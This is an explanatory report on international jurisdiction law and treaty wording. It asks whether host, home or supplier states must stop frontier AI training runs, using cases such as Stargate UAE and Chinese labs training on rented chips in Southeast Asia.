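# Which State Must Stop a Frontier AI Training Run: Host-State and Home-State Responsibility When Labs and Data Centres Cross Borders

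## What decides which state may regulate a training run?

A company from state A can train an AI model in a data centre in state B, on chips whose export state C controls, and all three states may claim authority over the training run. The law of jurisdiction, the rules on how far a state's authority reaches, governs such claims. Most of these rules are customary, which means that they grow out of what states do and accept as binding. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* points out that no overarching treaty sets them down. Courts and governments developed them in disputes over ship collisions, cartels and terrorism, not AI training. For a state that has promised not to develop frontier AI, they settle the preliminary question of which training runs it has the power to stop.

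A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Frontier runs are the largest of their time. Renunciation here means a state's promise not to develop frontier AI, understood as no training run above a set number of FLOP. The law in this section is the same whatever that number is. A lab is an organisation that designs and trains models, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It can run the machines itself or rent them from a cloud operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, counts a company as an operator if it runs a data centre's operations or provides cloud services from it.

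The host state is the one on whose territory the data centre stands. A home state is the state of nationality of a company or person, so a single run can have two home states, the lab's and the operator's. The supplier state is the one whose export controls cover the chips, wherever the data centre stands.

### Making a rule and carrying it out

Jurisdiction has separate parts. The *Restatement (Fourth)*, the American Law Institute's 2018 statement of US foreign relations law, defines jurisdiction to prescribe as the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct, and jurisdiction to enforce as the authority to compel people to comply with the law (cited in Ryngaert, 2021, *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*). A third part, the authority of courts to hear cases, matters less here. A state can have the authority to make law without the authority to enforce it, and the best-known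 explanation of why comes from a case about a collision at sea.

On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, collided on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested, and the two governments agreed to submit the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. The Permanent Court ruled in 1927.

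France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Court agreed with Turkey, on the ground that nobody may presume limits on a state's independence. But it also held that, without a permissive rule from custom or treaty, a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory. The Court left states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their own law, in their own courts, to events abroad. Demons was on a French ship on the high seas when the collision happened, but Turkish police arrested him in a Turkish port.

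For computing, this means that a renouncing state may pass a law forbidding its companies to train above the threshold anywhere. It may not send inspectors to switch off machines in a foreign data centre unless the host state agrees. Otherwise, it has to enforce the law through what it can reach at home, such as the parent company's bank accounts or directors who return. Richardson and colleagues similarly note that several governments may claim authority over one data centre, but whether any of them can control it depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

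Loder disputed the permissive half of the judgment even in 1927. In *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, he argued that a state's criminal law could have no binding force outside its own territory, which he saw as a logical consequence of the independence of states. Later practice settled somewhere between his view and the majority's. According to Ryngaert, states today mostly follow a 1935 Harvard research draft, under which a state may regulate conduct only if it can name a recognised ground for doing so. The ban on enforcing abroad has lasted better, although Ryngaert notes that it has come under pressure in cyberspace.

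### The grounds on which a state can make rules

Territory is the least contested basis for jurisdiction. A state may make rules for what happens within its borders, whoever does it, so the host state has a claim to regulate a foreign lab's training run there. Ryngaert gives two reasons for the principle. Wrongdoing mainly disturbs public order in the place where it occurs, and the evidence is usually there too. The second reason is strong for a training run, since the chips, the power supply and many of the records are in one building or a few.

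However, many states treat an offence as committed on their territory if any one of its constituent elements took place there. This is called subjective territoriality when the act began in the state and objective territoriality when it was completed there. An engineer in London who starts and steers a run on machines in the Gulf has arguably done part of the act in London, so the United Kingdom could claim territorial jurisdiction even though all the computation takes place abroad. It is unclear how strong the link must be. Ryngaert doubts that a fleeting one is enough, such as an email that happens to pass through a server in the country. Steering a run for weeks seems a much stronger link, though no court appears to have considered the question.

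The effects principle goes further and covers conduct that takes place wholly abroad but has consequences at home. The Court used a version of it in the *Lotus* case, reasoning that the collision had taken effect on the Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory. The principle is now used mainly in competition law. Ryngaert cites a 1993 case in which the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to reinsurers based in Britain, although British rules already covered them, because their agreements hurt insurers in the United States.

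A state worried about a foreign training run might claim jurisdiction based on effects in its territory, but this ground fits awkwardly because much of what the state fears comes later, when someone uses or steals the finished model. Under section 402 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, published in 1987, a state could regulate foreign conduct that has a substantial effect on its territory or "is intended to have" one. Section 409 of its successor, the *Restatement (Fourth)*, as reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page of an open legal casebook, covers only conduct that has such an effect. Under that wording, a state would struggle to regulate a foreign run before the model had any effect there. Even the older wording might not help, because a lab that trains a model seldom intends the harm that other governments fear.

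Nationality is the most important ground for the home state. A state may regulate its own nationals, including companies and other legal persons, wherever they are. Ryngaert calls this principle largely uncontested, though he finds weak the traditional argument that nationals owe their state obedience abroad because it protects them there. He gives more weight to other reasons, including the host state's expectation that the home state will take some responsibility for what its nationals do. Several states have used the principle to make their companies check for human rights and environmental risks throughout their foreign supply chains, and few governments have objected.

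Many states prosecute a national for conduct abroad only if the conduct is also a crime where it happened, which could weaken the principle in practice. If a renouncing state kept this restriction, its ban would not cover its labs' training runs in states that had not renounced. Ryngaert finds no sign that international law requires the restriction, so the renouncing state could leave it out of its statute.

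The other recognised grounds cover foreign acts that threaten a state's security, crimes against its nationals, and offences so grave that any state may prosecute them. None depends on where equipment came from, so a supplier state that wants to regulate the use of its chips abroad has to argue from one of the general grounds. Security is the obvious candidate, and it can be interpreted broadly because states have wide freedom to decide what threatens them.

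These grounds overlap, and customary law does not rank them. The host state often goes first in criminal cases, but Ryngaert puts this down to convenience, since it can more easily get hold of the suspect. The *Restatement (Third)* offered a tie-breaker, which it treated as a rule of international law. Under this rule, a state with a valid ground still had to hold back where regulating would be unreasonable in view of other states' interests. The *Restatement (Fourth)* reduced the rule to a guide for reading American statutes. Ryngaert agrees with the *Fourth* that too few states follow such a rule for it to count as custom, but he thinks older principles, such as the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs, lead to something similar. So the host and home states may both have a valid claim to regulate the same training run.

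### Which state a company belongs to

All of this assumes that a company has a nationality, which is less obvious than it is for a person. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction* judgment (1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company set up in Toronto in 1911 to build an electricity system in Catalonia through subsidiaries, three of which were also Canadian. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of shareholders it described as Belgian, and lost.

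The International Court of Justice reasoned that a wrong to the company is not a wrong to its shareholders, even if they lose money by it, and that the company was Canadian. Traditionally, a company belongs to the state under whose law it was incorporated and where it has its registered office. Some governments also wanted a seat of management or centre of control in the country, or a large block of shares in local hands, but the court found that no such test had won general acceptance. It still listed the company's other ties to Canada: more than fifty years under Canadian law, accounts and share registers in the country, many years of board meetings there, and an entry in the tax authorities' records.

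That left open what to do with a company whose ties to its state of incorporation exist only on paper. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts statements of international law, took up the point in Article 9 of its Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection. Incorporation remains the rule. Another state takes the place of the state of incorporation only if all of the following hold:

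- nationals of another state or states control the company;
- the company has no substantial business activities in the state of incorporation;
- its seat of management and its financial control are both in one other state.

If a company is managed in one foreign state and financially controlled from another, it keeps the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. The Commission wanted each company to have only one state of nationality, so that several governments could not bring claims over the same injury.

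Some national laws base jurisdiction on ownership instead. The United States treats foreign subsidiaries as American in its sanctions rules if Americans control them. Ryngaert reports that other governments have protested, but the United States has kept the practice. American chip rules depend on where a company or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) has its headquarters.

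The answers can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that an American lab sets up a subsidiary in the United Arab Emirates, with its registered office in Abu Dhabi, to run a data centre and train a model there. The subsidiary's managers work in London. The parent in California owns all the shares and controls the money. Now suppose the lab had instead registered the subsidiary in Luxembourg, where it does no business, with everything else the same.

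| Test | Registered in Abu Dhabi | Registered in Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation and registered office | Emirati | Luxembourgish |
| Article 9 | Emirati, because it does substantial business there | Luxembourgish, because management and financial control are in different states |
| Seat of management | British | British |
| Ownership | American | American |

The Luxembourg result under Article 9 is strange. The Commission wrote the exception for just this kind of paper company, yet it does not apply here because the subsidiary's managers are in London while its finances are controlled from California. If the managers moved to California, the subsidiary would become American. A lab could easily arrange its offices to keep a convenient nationality.

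If the United Kingdom were the renouncing state and had promised to control "its companies", neither version of the subsidiary would count as one under the first two tests, even though the managers give every instruction from London. The British government could still regulate the managers themselves, because it has territorial jurisdiction over what they do in London and nationality jurisdiction over any British citizens among them, wherever they go.

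In *Barcelona Traction*, the Court also discussed "lifting the veil", which means looking past a company to the people behind it. National courts sometimes do this to stop fraud or to prevent a company from evading its legal obligations, and governments did it on a large scale during the two world wars to find enemy owners behind neutral-looking firms. The Court accepted that the veil could also be lifted in international law, but only in special circumstances, and the case concerned whether shareholders could benefit. It would be a stretch to rely on this against a lab that had merely picked a convenient place to register.

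The incorporation rule is a rule of diplomatic protection. Article 1 of the Commission's *2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, defines diplomatic protection as one state holding another responsible, by peaceful means, for a wrongful injury to one of its nationals. The rule therefore determines which state may complain when another state mistreats a company. It doesn't determine which state must keep the company in check, and a renunciation treaty could expressly set a different test for that.

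### May and must

Territorial jurisdiction allows the host state to stop a foreign lab's run, and nationality jurisdiction allows the home state to forbid its own lab's run abroad, but neither principle obliges a state to act. Similarly, under the Commission's commentary on diplomatic protection, a state may choose whether to take up its national's claim. Ryngaert also writes that custom may authorise any state to prosecute the gravest crimes but does not require it to.

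Obligations to exercise jurisdiction come from treaties or from some other specific duty. Ryngaert's examples show that treaty drafters distinguish between permitting jurisdiction and requiring it. The UN Convention against Torture requires a state to establish jurisdiction over torture that its nationals commit, including abroad. Under the UN Convention against Corruption, jurisdiction over nationals is generally optional, but it becomes compulsory when the suspect is in the state's territory and the state refuses to extradite solely because the suspect is its national.

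A renunciation treaty could follow either model. A clause like the one on torture would require the home state to outlaw runs above the threshold by its nationals wherever they trained, while a clause like the general one on corruption would only allow it to. A state that promises only that it "will not develop frontier AI" has accepted neither clause, though it has jurisdiction over the foreign lab on its soil and over its own lab abroad. Whether it breaks its promise by leaving them alone depends on how those words are read, and on whether it owes a separate duty of due diligence, which a state meets by making reasonable efforts to prevent harm, even if the harm occurs.

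## Where do frontier labs and their computing power sit?

The Abu Dhabi subsidiary in the last section was hypothetical, but real labs similarly spread their staff, legal entities and machines across borders. What a renunciation would stop depends on where each of these is located, and companies disclose only some of this information.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. It started there in 2010 as an independent company, DeepMind, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a research group based mostly in California. The English company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, still exists, and its ultimate parent is Alphabet, the American holding company that also owns Google. "Google DeepMind" is the name of a division, so its researchers in London, California and elsewhere may not all have the same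 legal employer.

It is harder to find out where the training happens. Google wrote in its technical reports on the early generations of Gemini that it had trained them on its own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), in several data centres, but it did not name the data centres or the countries. Most of the machines are probably in the United States, but this is a guess based on Google having most of its large sites there.

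The location of the machines matters a great deal for a British promise. If Google trained part of a Gemini model in a British data centre, the United Kingdom would be a host state in the ordinary sense. If all the machines are in the United States, the United Kingdom's only links to the run are the English company, its staff and any instructions they send. Whether steering a run from London counts as training there is unsettled. The United Kingdom has jurisdiction over DeepMind Technologies Limited and could pass a law requiring the company to disclose where the runs take place.

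The case is otherwise fairly simple. One corporate group designs the chips, runs the data centres and employs the researchers, so the United States is the home state of both the parent and the operator, as well as the supplier state.

### American clusters in the Gulf

In Abu Dhabi, the location is public but the division of roles is less clear. People often confuse two overlapping projects there, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out. The UAE-US AI Campus is a master plan for up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres, originally on one site of about 26 square kilometres. Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1 GW cluster whose first 200 megawatts (MW) were due in 2026. The rest of the campus is still only planned.

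Even the plan for a single site is now in doubt. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Four of the six people familiar with the project who then spoke to Reuters expected the planners to spread the 5 GW over several sites across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase is going ahead at its current site.

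Moving the later phases would not change the host state, since all the sites would be in the UAE. It might make the campus worse for frontier training, because large runs work best when the chips are close together. It could also affect how a renunciation should be drafted, because if the limit applied to each data centre instead of each run, a lab could split one run between several sites and stay under the limit at each.

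The roles in Stargate UAE are roughly as follows:

- Owner: G42, an Abu Dhabi AI firm, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Press accounts do not name the legal owner of the buildings or the chips outright.
- Builder: G42 is responsible for construction. Khazna Data Centers, a UAE company, is putting up the data centre, and the Dubai contractor ALEC Holdings has worked on the first 200 MW.
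- Operator: when the partners announced the cluster in May 2025, they gave this role to OpenAI and Oracle, both American.
- Tenant: OpenAI is the likely main user, though Khazna's chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, has spoken only of handing capacity to customers.

Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners.

Reports on progress come mainly from people with an interest in the project. In February 2026 ALEC told the Dubai stock exchange that the building structures were up and that mechanical and electrical work was well underway, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports that in May the UAE's ambassador to the United States announced the arrival of the first batch of advanced chips. In August Jasmin said in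 Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that builders had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and were installing equipment inside, and that he expected to hand over capacity before the end of the year.

In late October, The National reported that it was still unclear how far the cluster's first phase had progressed. A month later, the newspaper's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* described the whole cluster in the future tense. Nobody seems to have publicly reported any capacity running by then.

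It is also unclear how much training anyone will do there. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, and the ambassador has talked of serving roughly half the world's population. Both were describing inference, which means running a finished model for its users. A promise not to train above a set number of FLOP would not restrict inference. But the same Nvidia chips can do both training and inference, so a host state can't tell from the building alone whether its promise applies.

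The UAE depends on the US government for the chips. EnterpriseAM reports that a US rule from July 2026 allows G42 and its computing company, Core42, to buy advanced American chips without a licence until April 2027.

Saudi Arabia's equivalent is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. It has narrower access to American chips, under a licence that the United States can revoke. In 2025 Washington approved sales to Humain and G42 of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Humain announced plans for an 84 MW project with Nvidia in October 2026 and wants more than 6 GW of data centres by 2034. Because Humain is a Saudi state company, the host state and the operator's home state are the same when it trains models in Saudi Arabia. A Saudi renunciation would cover those training runs on almost any reading.

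### Chinese labs on rented American chips

The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies can rent time on those chips in other countries, and appear to do so on a large scale. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. According to TechSpot, people with direct knowledge of the arrangements told the Financial Times much the same, and said the work took place in data centres that foreign companies own in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

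People in the industry call this "train abroad, run inference at home", according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the Chinese magazine Caijing on the growing risks of using Southeast Asian computing power. The article also cites figures from the research firm Structure Research for Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where contracted data centre capacity has grown from less than 400 MW at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 GW now. Some of that capacity may be for non-Chinese customers or for uses other than AI.

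The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that by the end of 2026 about 24% of China's total computing capacity would come from remote access to data centres abroad, three quarters of them in Southeast Asia, and that the share would reach 31% a year later. These figures come from iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), a Portuguese-language report. The institute calls this computing power hard to measure, because cloud companies rarely reveal who their customers are or how much each one uses, and Chinese firms disclose very little. This secrecy is also a problem for a renouncing host state, because Malaysia, for example, could not stop a foreign run above the threshold if it did not know that a customer was training one.

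Some Chinese companies run their own data centres abroad. Alibaba Cloud has six in Malaysia, three in Johor and three around Kuala Lumpur, and opened the newest in November 2026. Chinese cloud companies and data centre operators are also expanding in Thailand and Indonesia (Caixin Global, 2026).

Other Chinese companies rent from foreign firms, and one recent deal involves four countries. Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power for AI, reportedly has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent. Under one of these deals, Tencent is to use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relays these claims from a Financial Times story based on unnamed sources. It is unclear whether Tencent wants the chips for training.

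A training run on 6,000 chips could exceed a plausible compute limit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists two thresholds that governments have used, 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in a US executive order that is no longer in force. A chip of this generation can perform very roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At a third of that rate, 6,000 chips would perform 5 × 10^18 operations a second, passing 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days and 10^26 FLOP in between seven and eight months. At the same rate per chip, the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 and for Humain would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 40 days.

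The most specific public accusation concerns Moonshot, the Chinese start-up that makes the Kimi models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, alleged that Moonshot had trained on GB300 chips in Thailand to get around US export controls. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied the next day that China opposed politicising trade and technology but, as quoted by 华尔街见闻, did not address the Thai chips.

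Governments can obstruct these deals without a treaty. In October 2026 Tencent signed a five-year, $7 billion contract with Oracle for capacity equal to 100,000 modern training chips, but the deal collapsed within weeks. Neither company explained why, but iG cites press reports of pressure from both Beijing and Washington. If those reports are right, the customer's home state and the supplier state both objected. In November Chinese companies were trying to reserve more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new American restrictions, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Washington issued new rules on remote access later that month.

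Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all have their headquarters in China, but the holding company at the top of each group is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Under the incorporation rule from *Barcelona Traction*, those parents are Caymanian unless the narrow exception for paper companies applies. If China renounced frontier AI and promised to control "its companies", the promise would clearly cover the subsidiaries incorporated in mainland China, but it would be less clear whether it covered a contract that the Cayman parent, or a subsidiary in Singapore, signed with a data centre in Johor.

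### How common foreign operators are

Richardson and colleagues searched for data centre projects in 193 countries to measure how often the operator comes from a different state than the one hosting the data centre. They started by putting a standard question to the AI search tool Perplexity, then checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion in total. Few projects publish their chip counts, so they used the reported investment as a stand-in for computing power.

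| Operator's nationality | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Same as the host state (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

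American companies operate fairly few projects, but these include many of the most expensive ones, especially among projects reported as being for AI. The big weakness in the data is that more than half the projects have no identified operator (bottom row), perhaps because some were still plans. Among projects with an identified operator, those operated by American companies account for about three quarters of the investment.

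Richardson and colleagues write that foreign companies operate projects that make up about 53% of the investment. That figure seems to be the sum of the American and Chinese shares, but most of the Chinese share is in China, where those firms are not foreign. Chinese projects outside China account for only 1% of the investment, so the foreign share is nearer 49%.

They also estimate how much of the world's computing power might be under American jurisdiction. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, puts 54% of world capacity inside the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% brings the total to about 76%. This total counts every project without a known operator as non-American, which probably makes it too low, but the scarcity of public data on Chinese data centres pushes it up.

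The survey is of limited use for the cases above. Its data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the partners announced Stargate UAE and before much of the construction in Johor. It also covers operators, not their customers. A Chinese lab that rents machines in Malaysia from an American company adds to the American share, so the 0% in the Chinese row does not show where Chinese labs train.

### Three levels of control

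Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), sort computing power by the kinds of control that states have over it. They ask how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, what nationality the data centres' owners have, and what nationality the chip vendors have. These three questions correspond roughly to the host state, one of the possible home states and the supplier state.

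ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* summarises a census of nine large public cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market. The providers had 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large, connected data centres, and 132 of these had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in only 33 countries, nine of which had chips suited only to inference. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also had a domestic provider, although the census left out smaller local companies. Most of the chips came from Nvidia.

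To apply to renunciation, the scheme would need a level for the lab, because a public cloud provider rents the same machines to customers from many countries, and the customer decides to start a training run. A cluster's nationality also depends on whether one looks at its owner, as Hawkins and colleagues do, or its operator, as Richardson and colleagues do. If G42 turns out to own Stargate UAE, the cluster is Emirati by owner and American by operator.

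The table below lists the site and the companies involved in each case. The entries for Stargate UAE come from the partners' plans, and those for the Southeast Asian cases come largely from press reports.

| Case | Site | Operator | Lab | Lab's ultimate parent | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google data centres, countries not disclosed | Google (US) | Google DeepMind (London and elsewhere) | Alphabet (US) | Google (US) |
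| Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi, UAE | OpenAI and Oracle (US) | Probably OpenAI (US) | OpenAI (US) | Nvidia (US) |
| Humain's 84 MW project | Saudi Arabia | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Humain or its customers | For Humain, the Public Investment Fund (Saudi Arabia) | Nvidia (US) |
| Alibaba and ByteDance in rented data centres | Malaysia and Singapore | Foreign companies, not named | Alibaba and ByteDance (China) | Cayman Islands companies with headquarters in China | Nvidia (US) |
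| Alibaba Cloud's own sites | Malaysia | Alibaba Cloud (China) | Alibaba or its customers | For Alibaba, a Cayman Islands company with headquarters in China | Not disclosed |
| Tencent through Nscale | Indonesia | Nscale (UK) | Tencent (China) | Cayman Islands company with headquarters in China | Nvidia (US) |

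## Must a renouncing state stop foreign firms from training on its territory?

Suppose that the United Arab Emirates promised not to develop frontier AI, and OpenAI then trained a model above the limit at Stargate UAE. Whether the UAE had broken its promise would depend on the wording. States have made similar promises about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the wordings differ on this point. The table quotes the main ones. "Natural persons" are human beings, and "legal persons" are entities, such as companies, that the law treats as persons.

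| Provision | Operative words | Whose acts it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, 1968), Article II | "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons" | The state's own |
| NPT, Article III(1), on inspections | Material in peaceful activities "within the territory of such State" or under its jurisdiction or control elsewhere | Anyone's |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), Article 1 | "prohibit and prevent in their respective territories" | Anyone's, on the broad reading |
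| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC, 1972), Article IV | "prohibit and prevent" within the territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere" | Anyone's |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC, 1993), Article VII(1)(a) | "Prohibit natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory" | Every person's and company's |
| CWC, Article VII(1)(b) | "Not permit in any place under its control" | Anyone's |

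### Promises about the state's own conduct

Under Article II of the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons undertakes not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them from anyone, not to make or acquire them, and not to seek or receive help in making them. The text is on the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. *Understanding the Text of the Treaty*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington think tank, likewise describes these as duties of the non-nuclear states themselves.

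Article II does not forbid a state from hosting another country's nuclear weapons. Article VII suggests that the drafters knew this, because it preserves the right of groups of states to agree on "the total absence of nuclear weapons in their respective territories". States would have little need for such agreements if Article II already banned foreign weapons from their territory.

NATO relies on this gap. The United States keeps roughly a hundred nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, all of which joined the NPT as non-nuclear states. American troops guard the bombs, and only the US president can authorise their use, but several of the host air forces train to drop them in a war. In 1967, during the treaty negotiations, the United States told its allies how it interpreted the draft. It said that stationing the bombs would not transfer the weapons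 or control over them until someone decided to go to war, and that the treaty would no longer apply after that.

Many non-aligned states reject this reading. They argue that the NPT contains no exception for war, and that training another country's pilots prepares for a transfer of control, which the treaty forbids whether made "directly, or indirectly". Critics add that many governments signed without knowing of the American reading. Its defenders reply that Washington made it public in 1968, before the treaty entered into force, and that states joined anyway. Russia criticised the practice for years, then announced in 2023 that it would station its own weapons in Belarus, citing the American example.

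The critics have a good point about wartime, since the treaty's text does not mention lapsing. But their argument concerns who would control the bombs, not where the bombs are, so it does not close the peacetime gap in Article II.

On this model, the UAE could host OpenAI's training run without breaking its promise, because it would be in breach only if the run were its own. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what a company does on its instructions or under its direction, but owning the company is not enough. If G42 did the training, other governments would have to show more than that the president's brother controls the firm. The UAE could even accept a copy of OpenAI's finished model, because the renunciation considered here covers only training runs and does not forbid a state to "otherwise acquire" a model.

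Of the provisions in the table, Article II looks most like a bare promise that a state "will not develop frontier AI". The usual rule for interpreting treaties starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. One could argue from that purpose that a state defeats its own promise by hosting frontier training. But the NATO case suggests that governments with a strong interest in the narrow reading will adopt it and can maintain it for decades despite objections.

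### Promises about a territory

Latin American governments wanted to close this gap. The Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a promise like Article II would have allowed Cuba to host them as long as Soviet troops kept control. In the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967), usually called the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the parties agreed to prohibit and prevent the manufacture, storage, installation and deployment of nuclear weapons in their territories.

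Article 1 is not entirely clear about whose acts it covers. It mentions acts by the parties themselves, acts on someone's behalf, and acts "in any other way". A foreign army that keeps its own weapons on a party's soil for its own purposes fits only the last of these phrases. Other articles support reading Article 1 broadly enough to cover that army. Under Article 12, inspectors check that nobody carries out banned activities with materials or weapons "introduced from abroad". Under Article 14, each party reports twice a year that no prohibited activity has occurred in its territory, whoever might have carried it out. Under Article 16, a party can request an inspection if it suspects a banned activity in another party's territory, or anywhere else "on such latter Party's behalf". A party is therefore responsible for banned activities by anyone in its territory, but abroad only for its own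 acts and those done on its behalf.

The parties to Tlatelolco also promise not to encourage or authorise the making of nuclear weapons. A similar clause in an AI treaty might cover a host government that licensed a new cluster, or arranged its power supply, knowing that a foreign lab would use it for a training run above the treaty's limit.

Article IV of the BWC, which NTI reproduces, requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development and production of biological weapons in its territory. Tlatelolco uses the same two verbs, but Article IV does not specify whose activities the state must stop, so it covers a foreign company's laboratory as well as a local one.

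The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is more specific. Under Article VII(1)(a), a party must ban the forbidden activities for everyone on its territory and back the ban with criminal law (text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Under Article VII(1)(b), it must also not permit those activities in any place it controls, even one over which it has no legal authority, such as land its army occupies abroad. A further clause requires it to extend the criminal law to its own citizens when they act abroad.

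Toxic chemicals, like AI chips, mostly have legitimate uses, so a criminal ban alone would not do much. Article VI of the CWC also requires states to regulate and oversee activities with these chemicals, according to *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification. A host state would similarly have to oversee data centres used mostly for permitted work.

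The choice of verb affects how much the host must achieve. Suppose that Malaysia had renounced frontier AI, and that a foreign lab secretly passed the limit in a rented data centre in Johor:

- If Malaysia had promised to prohibit such runs, it would have kept its word by passing a law with penalties and applying it once it found out.
- If it had promised to prevent them, the question would be whether it had tried hard enough.
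- If it had promised that no such run would take place on its territory, it would be in breach however hard it had tried.

The middle reading follows the approach the International Court of Justice took in 2007 in Bosnia's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention. The court held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but does not break this duty merely because genocide happens. It expected more from states with more influence over the people involved. Malaysia would have considerable influence over a data centre in Johor, since it could send in the police or cut off the electricity.

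A site that another government controls, such as a military base, is harder to deal with. The BWC Ad Hoc Group, in which states negotiated a protocol on declarations and inspections between 1995 and 2001, tried to write a rule for such sites. One draft would have required each state to declare the relevant facilities on its territory "regardless of the form of their ownership or control". For facilities under another state's jurisdiction or control, the negotiators left two options in square brackets to mark that they had not agreed. The host would either declare nothing or at least report that the facility existed. The talks failed, so neither option became law.

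An ordinary foreign-owned data centre is under the host state's jurisdiction like any other business, but governments have started to agree on exceptions. Estonia keeps backup copies of state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the site much the same protection as an embassy. If a state hosted a training cluster on such terms, it could not send in inspectors without the other government's consent. A promise that covered only places under the host's jurisdiction might not apply to the site.

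Article II of the NPT covers only what a non-nuclear-weapon state itself does, but the treaty's inspections also cover private and foreign plants on its territory. Under Article III(1), the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities there, whoever owns the material or the plant. Safeguards are the accounts and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They have to include private and foreign plants because material from any of them could end up in the state's weapons.

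An AI treaty could apply the same idea to chips. The UAE might then be allowed to let OpenAI train in Abu Dhabi, but it would have to admit inspectors to the cluster, who could confirm that the UAE was not doing its own training runs there.

### What a host has to know

Even a state that has promised nothing has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" to violate the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice relied partly on this principle in the leading case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

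Much of the judgment concerns how to prove what a state knew. The judges held that control over a territory does not in itself show that the state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, nor does it shift the burden of proof. But when another government asks for an explanation, the state cannot only plead ignorance, and it may have to give some account of how it used the means it had to find out. An injured state can rarely collect evidence on foreign soil, so it may rely on circumstantial evidence if this leaves no reasonable doubt.

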